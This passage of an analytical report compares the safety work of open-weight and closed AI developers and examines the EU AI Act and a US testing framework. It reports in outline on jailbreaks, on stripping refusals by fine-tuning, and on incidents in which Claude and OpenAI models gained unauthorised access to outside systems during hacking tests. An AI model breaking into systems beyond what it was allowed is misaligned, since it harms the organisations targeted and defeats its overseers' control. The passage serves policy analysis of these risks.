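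Many of the criticisms had little to do with open weights. The reviewers told Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish full safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous. A company can publish one whether its models are open or closed. Z.ai helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues in November, after the index came out, but helping to propose an industry standard does not commit Z.ai to following it.

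*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures only how much companies disclose. IBM, which publishes its Granite models, scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The five open developers outscored the eight closed ones overall and in every broad area, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). In an earlier edition, open developers disclosed less than closed ones about their models' effects after release, because they had less control over how people used the models.

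Stanford University (2025) cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the average. IBM and AI21 Labs account for much of the open group's lead, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclose little. The two indexes seem to disagree partly because the safety index doesn't cover IBM or AI21, and partly because disclosure is not the same as safety.

Companies that mainly sell to other businesses, such as IBM, also scored above average for transparency. Business customers have lawyers and security teams who ask how a supplier made its product, whereas someone who downloads a free model may never contact its developer. Some of the transparency that seems to result from openness may therefore result from commercial aims.

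### Separating openness from other causes

Comparing open and closed models from one company holds its money, staff and country roughly constant. The table of contents in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2-Codex, a closed coding model, lists tests of virology, laboratory procedures and practical know-how. OpenAI also tested its open model, gpt-oss, in biology, including versions it had deliberately made more dangerous. In that respect, it did more work before releasing the open model, though it could do less afterwards.

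Google had similar resources but reported less for its open model. It has published a safety framework for its most advanced models and updated it to cover manipulation and models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. But Casper and colleagues found no tampering evaluation in Google's documents for Gemma 3. Google may have thought a smaller, less capable model needed less testing, which is reasonable if it checked what a modified Gemma could do. A lack of staff or money is unlikely to explain the omission at a company of Google's size.

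Open developers also differ greatly from one another, even though they all give up control of their weights. The Apertus team removed its models' refusals and had federal specialists test the modified models. Alibaba divides safety work between the Qwen team and a company-wide security team. The Future of Life Institute found Alibaba more open than its peers about how its models misbehave, but Alibaba mentioned no tampering evaluation in its Qwen3 documents.

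Size and money don't explain these differences well. Thinking Machines, a start-up, reported tests of modified models that much larger companies did not. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, which is small for a leading developer, but investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026, so it could presumably have paid for the tests missing from its GLM-5.2 documents. Mistral, one of Europe's leading AI companies, finished last in the safety index.

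A company's country may affect its safety work through the rules it has to follow. Graham Webster of Stanford, quoted by The Next Web, says China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. The index's reviewers criticised Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving the most serious risks to government guidance. A Chinese company could therefore do a lot of safety work that Western tests of hacking and biology would not detect. But Mistral and xAI got low grades, so weak practice isn't specific to China. Z.ai also answered the institute's survey, while Mistral and xAI did not.

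Another explanation is that many open models were never meant to be finished products. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that open models are often the output of research, and that volunteers and underfunded groups can't reliably pay for red teaming and monitoring year after year. A closed developer needs staff to run its service anyway, and they see new attacks in the logs and can report them to the team that trains the next model. If a clinic's chatbot built on an open model gives dangerous advice, the company that runs the chatbot has the logs, and the model's developer may never hear about it.

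This fits many of the interview findings about research institutes and community projects, such as the Beijing Academy's practice of publishing a model if it performs well. However, Tan and colleagues argue the point without measuring how many open models lack such a team. Their argument also fits the most capable open models poorly, because Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot all run hosted services and so have some of the staff and usage data that research groups lack.

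Openness accounts for most of the differences between open and closed developers' safety work after a model is released, but it does little to explain why so many developers publish no safety framework or safeguard tests.

### Safety work inside companies

Practice inside companies is also uneven, even at those that have put considerable effort into it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" in these studies includes safety, fairness, privacy and explaining a system's decisions. All the studies involved people who work on AI in industry, and 106 used interviews.

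The review found that workers have become more aware of responsible AI, more companies treat it as a routine part of the job, and more teams use guidelines and software tools for it. But many workers still lack training and organisational support, and the tools often don't suit a team's product or way of working. Companies have also begun to consult users and outside experts, though they often find it hard to do this well.

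Gao and colleagues heard much the same complaints from downstream developers, which suggests that open developers' problems with skills, support and tools are common across the industry. Deng and colleagues don't compare open and closed developers, so their review can't show which group struggles more. Company staff at least have an employer who could provide the training, while hobbyists have to find time for it on their own.

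The evidence has two large gaps. Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, so researchers know a lot about what workers say and very little about which changes make products safer. Only nine studies included participants from Asia, compared with 130 that included Americans, so the literature is almost no help in judging what happens inside Alibaba or Z.ai.

### Where closed developers fall short

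People also get past the safeguards on closed models. FAR.AI, which helped defeat the safeguards of 21 open models, also found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two closed ones, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, The Next Web reported. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma et al., 2026) found both open and closed models highly vulnerable when testers tried to get around their safeguards.

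The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had 10 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of working, that would be only about 7% per attempt. A developer who tested each attack once could therefore report a low success rate for a model that an attacker who makes 10 attempts would get past around half the time. The report also found that attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads had become less successful.

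Closed developers can fix such weaknesses, but only after they notice them. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during hacking tests. It found three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some relevant ones. The fourth incident happened in January, and the company did not discover it until August, while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR.

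In this case, central control let Anthropic find the incident in its records and notify those affected. But the company overlooked the incident for about seven months, and outsiders had to rely on it to search its own files. OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face's servers during tests, and Hugging Face detected that attack.

Closed developers don't always tell the public what they see, either. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined how 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release and found uneven progress. It warns that companies increasingly share this information privately. Researchers and customers won't learn more from private sharing, though governments may.

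The companies with the highest safety grades have also taken back some of their promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped commitments to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Open developers make a similar argument when they say that withholding a model is pointless because someone else will publish one.

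Outside testing of closed models depends heavily on the developers' cooperation. CAISI could measure the full abilities of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 because it had access to versions without their outer filters. By contrast, SaferAI did not finish its test of a model whose safeguards stayed on. Tan and colleagues add that developers may monitor an auditor's work or cut off access, and that researchers often can't tell whether they are testing the version the public uses.

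A sceptical researcher can download the GLM-5.2 files that CAISI tested and repeat the tests years later. Repeating a test of Claude requires Anthropic to keep the tested version available and to let the researcher use it.

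## How regulation affects open-source AI developers

European Union law gives most developers of open models fewer duties than developers of closed ones, but not if their models are among the most powerful. The US government, by contrast, left open-weight models out of its voluntary testing scheme in August 2026, however capable they were.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Alliance's respondents had the AI Act most in mind among regulations. The Act sets rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since 2 August 2025, these providers have had to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give useful information to companies that build on the model. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

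EU rules apply to any developer that offers a model in Europe, including those based in China or the United States. The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines that uploading a model to a public site counts as offering it, and that the developer, not the site, is the provider. If several organisations build a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates the work.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the technical documentation, give information to downstream developers or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

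To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and make information about its design and use public. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the developer also can't make money from the model, for instance by selling a second licence to some users or demanding their data in return for access. The developer can still sell optional services if the free model works without them. Meta's Llama licence, which requires very large users to ask for permission, would probably fail these conditions.

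The Commission justifies the exemption partly by arguing that open models are already transparent. They are only partly transparent, because public weights don't show how the developer tested the model, and model cards often leave this out. A company that builds a clinic's chatbot on an exempt model can't use these rules to get the missing information.

Developers lose the exemption if their model has systemic risk, the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of these models must test them, including by red teaming, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Protecting the weights is useful only before an open release, while the developer can still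 decide not to publish them.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can test models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is therefore €15 million. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

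The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. More than 30 companies received one because they had neither published a training-data summary nor joined informal talks about complying. Their names are not public, so outsiders can't tell how many are open-source developers. An open-source licence doesn't remove the duty to publish a summary, so some recipients may be open-source developers who thought they were exempt.

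Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The ban clearly covers a website that undresses people in photographs. It is less clear whether the ban covers someone who uploads only the weights of an image model, because the Act distinguishes models from the systems built on them.

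### Two invented developers

Suppose a research institute in Lyon and a company in Singapore each train a chat model and publish it under a licence that meets all the conditions. To find out which duties they have, they can use the standard estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, every active weight is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust the weights. The formula counts only active weights because some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token.

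The institute's model has 32 billion active weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold for systemic risk. The company's model has 50 billion active weights and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, which gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20% above the threshold.

| Duty | Institute in Lyon | Company in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
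| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream developers | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | Yes, within two weeks |
| Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | No | Yes |

The company can do this calculation before training starts. Its two-week period begins as soon as it knows the model will pass the threshold, even if training will continue for months.

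The developer can then argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones and should not count as a systemic risk, but its duties continue while the European Commission considers the argument. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model, because it thinks the risk still exists and the developer has to keep managing it. This makes particular sense for open models, since users can remove the safeguards.

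The threshold is a crude measure of danger. If the company stopped training at 33 trillion tokens, it would stay just below 10²⁵ and probably have a model almost as capable. The institute could train its smaller model further on virology and make it more dangerous without coming near the threshold. The Commission could designate either model, but it would first have to notice the problem, and by then people may have downloaded the weights.

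### When a fine-tuner counts as a provider

People who fine-tune a model rarely become providers under the EU AI Act. The European Commission says this happens only if they significantly change how general, capable or risky the model is. As a rough guide, it looks at whether the fine-tuning used more than a third as much computing power as training the original model.

Suppose the doctor in Lisbon fine-tunes the institute's model on 100 million tokens of medical text. She would need about 5 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many, to reach a third of the computing used to train the original model. The Act also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they are free, so a hobbyist may have no duties under it.

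The calculation changes if the fine-tuner doesn't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, the guide then becomes a third of 10²³ operations, because the Commission generally treats models above 10²³ as general-purpose. Someone fine-tuning the institute's model would reach this at about 170 billion tokens. A laboratory that fine-tuned it on a trillion tokens of scientific papers would therefore exceed the guide only if it didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it. The exemption makes it more likely that a fine-tuner won't know the figure, because it frees the institute from writing the technical documentation in which the figure would normally appear.

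Fine-tuners who do become providers usually have to document only their own changes and data. If the original model has systemic risk, they take on the full set of duties. The Commission expects few fine-tuners to reach this point for now and says it may change its approach.

The amount of compute used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how it affects safety. Dombrowski and colleagues removed models' refusals with 51 training examples, using far less than a third of the compute that went into the original training. The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still decide that removing refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk. But someone who relies on that figure would conclude, probably correctly, that they can publish a version without refusals and have no duties as a provider.

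### How developers on Hugging Face mention the Act

Very few developers mention the Act in public. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched repositories created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. They found relevant mentions in 1,394 of about 4.2 million repository cards, or 0.033%. They also found 41 mentions in about a million discussions and 132 in 73 million notes on changes to repositories.

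About four in five of those cards included a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners said their model complied with the Act, while others said that users in the EU were responsible for following it. They rarely explained how anyone had complied, so the statements are almost impossible to check.

Nine cards included a claim that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. The owner of one model wrote that it was not a general-purpose model because its training had taken fewer than 10²³ operations. That threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines rather than the Act. Under the guidelines, a model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is good at a wide range of tasks. Even if the owner was right, anyone who used the model in a chatbot or a high-risk system could still have duties under other parts of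 the Act.

Stability AI retired its image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, explaining in a discussion that it wanted to tidy up its range of models and prepare for the Act's 2026 requirements. This is the study's clearest example of the Act affecting which models a developer offers, but the company didn't say how much each reason mattered.

Users did little to police one another. They reported a possible violation in 15 discussions, and one person started 10 of them. In three of those 10, other users reported this person for spam.

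The 0.033% figure is a poor measure of how many developers comply. The 4.2 million cards include those for datasets and demo apps, and for models alone the share is about 0.05%. Many of those models come from fine-tuners who have no duties as providers. A more useful study would list the developers who have duties and check whether each has published a training-data summary, even if the summary doesn't name the Act.

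Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also counted only English text, a serious limit for a study of an EU law, and left out repositories that require permission to access. Some owners may have restricted access in order to comply, so the study could have missed some of the most careful developers. Repeated text from the same owner may also have inflated some counts.

Other research that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite found that only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a machine-readable licence. Some of the others may state a licence elsewhere, but a developer who has published none can't qualify for the open-source exemption.

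### Lessons from earlier software laws

Open-source software developers had similar problems with earlier EU laws. Franke and colleagues surveyed 56 of them in a 2024 study of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. The developers complained about the time and cost of complying and struggled to judge whether they had done enough. In a 2025 Linux Foundation survey about the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, most respondents knew little or nothing about the law.

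Neither survey used a random sample, and people who dislike a law may be more willing to answer questions about it. Software developers also have different duties from those who publish AI models. Still, the complaints are similar to those of the AI developers Gao and colleagues surveyed, most of whom agreed that they lacked staff, time and technical knowledge.

The GDPR also gives some reason to expect improvement. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that statements about complying with it are now common, and it has applied since 2018. When their study ended, the Commission had been able to fine model providers under the AI Act for only a month. But more statements about the AI Act would not necessarily mean better practice if developers copied them from one another, as they do with safety disclaimers.

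### The US decision on open-weight models

President Trump ordered a voluntary testing framework in June 2026 that let companies have the government examine advanced models before release. The order came after Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws. On 4 August, officials told industry representatives at a private White House meeting that the government would not test open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

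*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites sources briefed on the framework as saying that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't define either term. During a 30-day review, the company would have to limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs. The framework also states that it doesn't restrict open models once they are public.

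Some officials and executives wanted to protect open development. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and argued that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, says open models improve AI's security, an argument his company and others made in the July letter. An exemption also helps smaller companies trying to catch up with the leaders, since a month's delay and the need for a secure facility would burden them proportionally more.

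A stronger argument is that Chinese developers probably wouldn't have taken part anyway. The framework depends on companies wanting to be on good terms with the US government, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). If the government had included open models, American developers might have waited for a review while their Chinese rivals released models immediately. Officials were separately negotiating possible limits on the use of Chinese models.

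The main argument against the exemption is that open models most need checking before release, because nobody can recall them afterward. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the models that most worry Washington include open ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted compulsory reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic competes with open developers, but his proposed rule would also have applied to its own models.

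An exemption from government review could even hurt the developers who receive it. Fortune reports that some expected customers to prefer closed models that the government had approved. A bank, for example, may choose a reviewed model over an unreviewed one without asking whether the unreviewed one is any less safe. Volunteering a model for review would have been an easy way to reduce this disadvantage, but companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could.

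### Changes since August

Officials had doubts about the exemption from the start. At the same 4 August meeting, they said they were considering extending the framework to open models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). Nine days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they matched the most advanced models.

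It is hard to tell whether officials made this change, because the framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials had shown it to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. A small company that wanted to meet the standards voluntarily would not have known what they were.

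The White House then moved further towards self-regulation. On 29 September, six leading AI companies signed a one-page accord that commits them to safety policies, audits and outside evaluations (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). They also promised to monitor their models in use. An open developer couldn't fully keep that promise, because it can monitor only the use of its models on its own service. A new federal task force, announced on 4 October, has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

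CAISI, the federal centre that tested GLM-5.2, has been one of the few public sources of independent tests, but it has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It also has a new name, no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The lack of published research matters more for open models than for closed ones. Users of a closed model benefit if the government privately tells the developer about a fault, but with an open model, the companies that run their own copies also need to know.

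The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain in which American companies could cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. This would give open developers a reason to accept outside testing, which the voluntary framework doesn't give them. But a schedule creates pressure to publish on time, so the evaluators would need the power to hold a model back. They would also have to test each model without its safeguards.

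### Whether the rules burden small developers

The EU's rules put little direct burden on the smallest developers, because most fine-tuners have no duties as providers. The heaviest duties fall on developers who can afford a great deal of computing. Suppose a processor does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. The company in Singapore would need about 8.3 million processor-hours for training, which would cost roughly $17 million. A company that can spend that much can usually afford to test its model, but a public project that gets its computing free may not have money for testers or lawyers.

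The institute in Lyon has a harder task. It has only two duties, but it must summarise 15 trillion tokens of text, much of which probably comes from datasets that other people compiled. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of 11,682 popular dataset cards, only 3.47% of which described where the data came from. The institute may have to investigate its sources itself, or write a vague summary and hope the Commission accepts it.

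Working out what the rules mean also takes up a larger share of a small team's resources. A team of five has to read the same guidelines as Meta, but without a legal department. The mistaken claim about 10²³ operations shows how easy those guidelines are to misread. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that hosting sites automatically check whether a model needs documentation and offer templates. A check based on a model's size, training data and licence could settle most cases in minutes, and would help small developers more than another exemption.

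No study has yet measured how much time open-source developers spend on the AI Act or how many have abandoned a model because of it. For now, the evidence supports complaints that the law is confusing better than claims that it is driving small developers out.

### Whether the exemptions leave the riskiest releases unchecked

This criticism fits the US framework much better than the EU's law. Under the framework as officials described it in August, an American company could publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos without any review. Including open models would have helped only if their developers had agreed to take part. Chinese developers have rules at home, but Graham Webster observed that catastrophic misuse is not the main focus of those rules.

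In the EU, the most powerful open models get no exemption, and Chinese developers who offer them there have the same duties as other developers. The gaps are among models that take less compute to train or modify. Training a model on dangerous biology data may take far less compute than the threshold, and so may removing the refusals from a larger model. Lowering the threshold to cover these cases would mostly add duties for harmless models like the institute's. The Commission could instead use its power to designate individual models, provided it has specialists watching for dangerous ones.

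The developer also does the required testing itself. The Commission's FAQ calls for adversarial testing but doesn't mention testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. An open-source developer can hardly assess its model's risks without such a test, so the Commission could reasonably ask to see the results.
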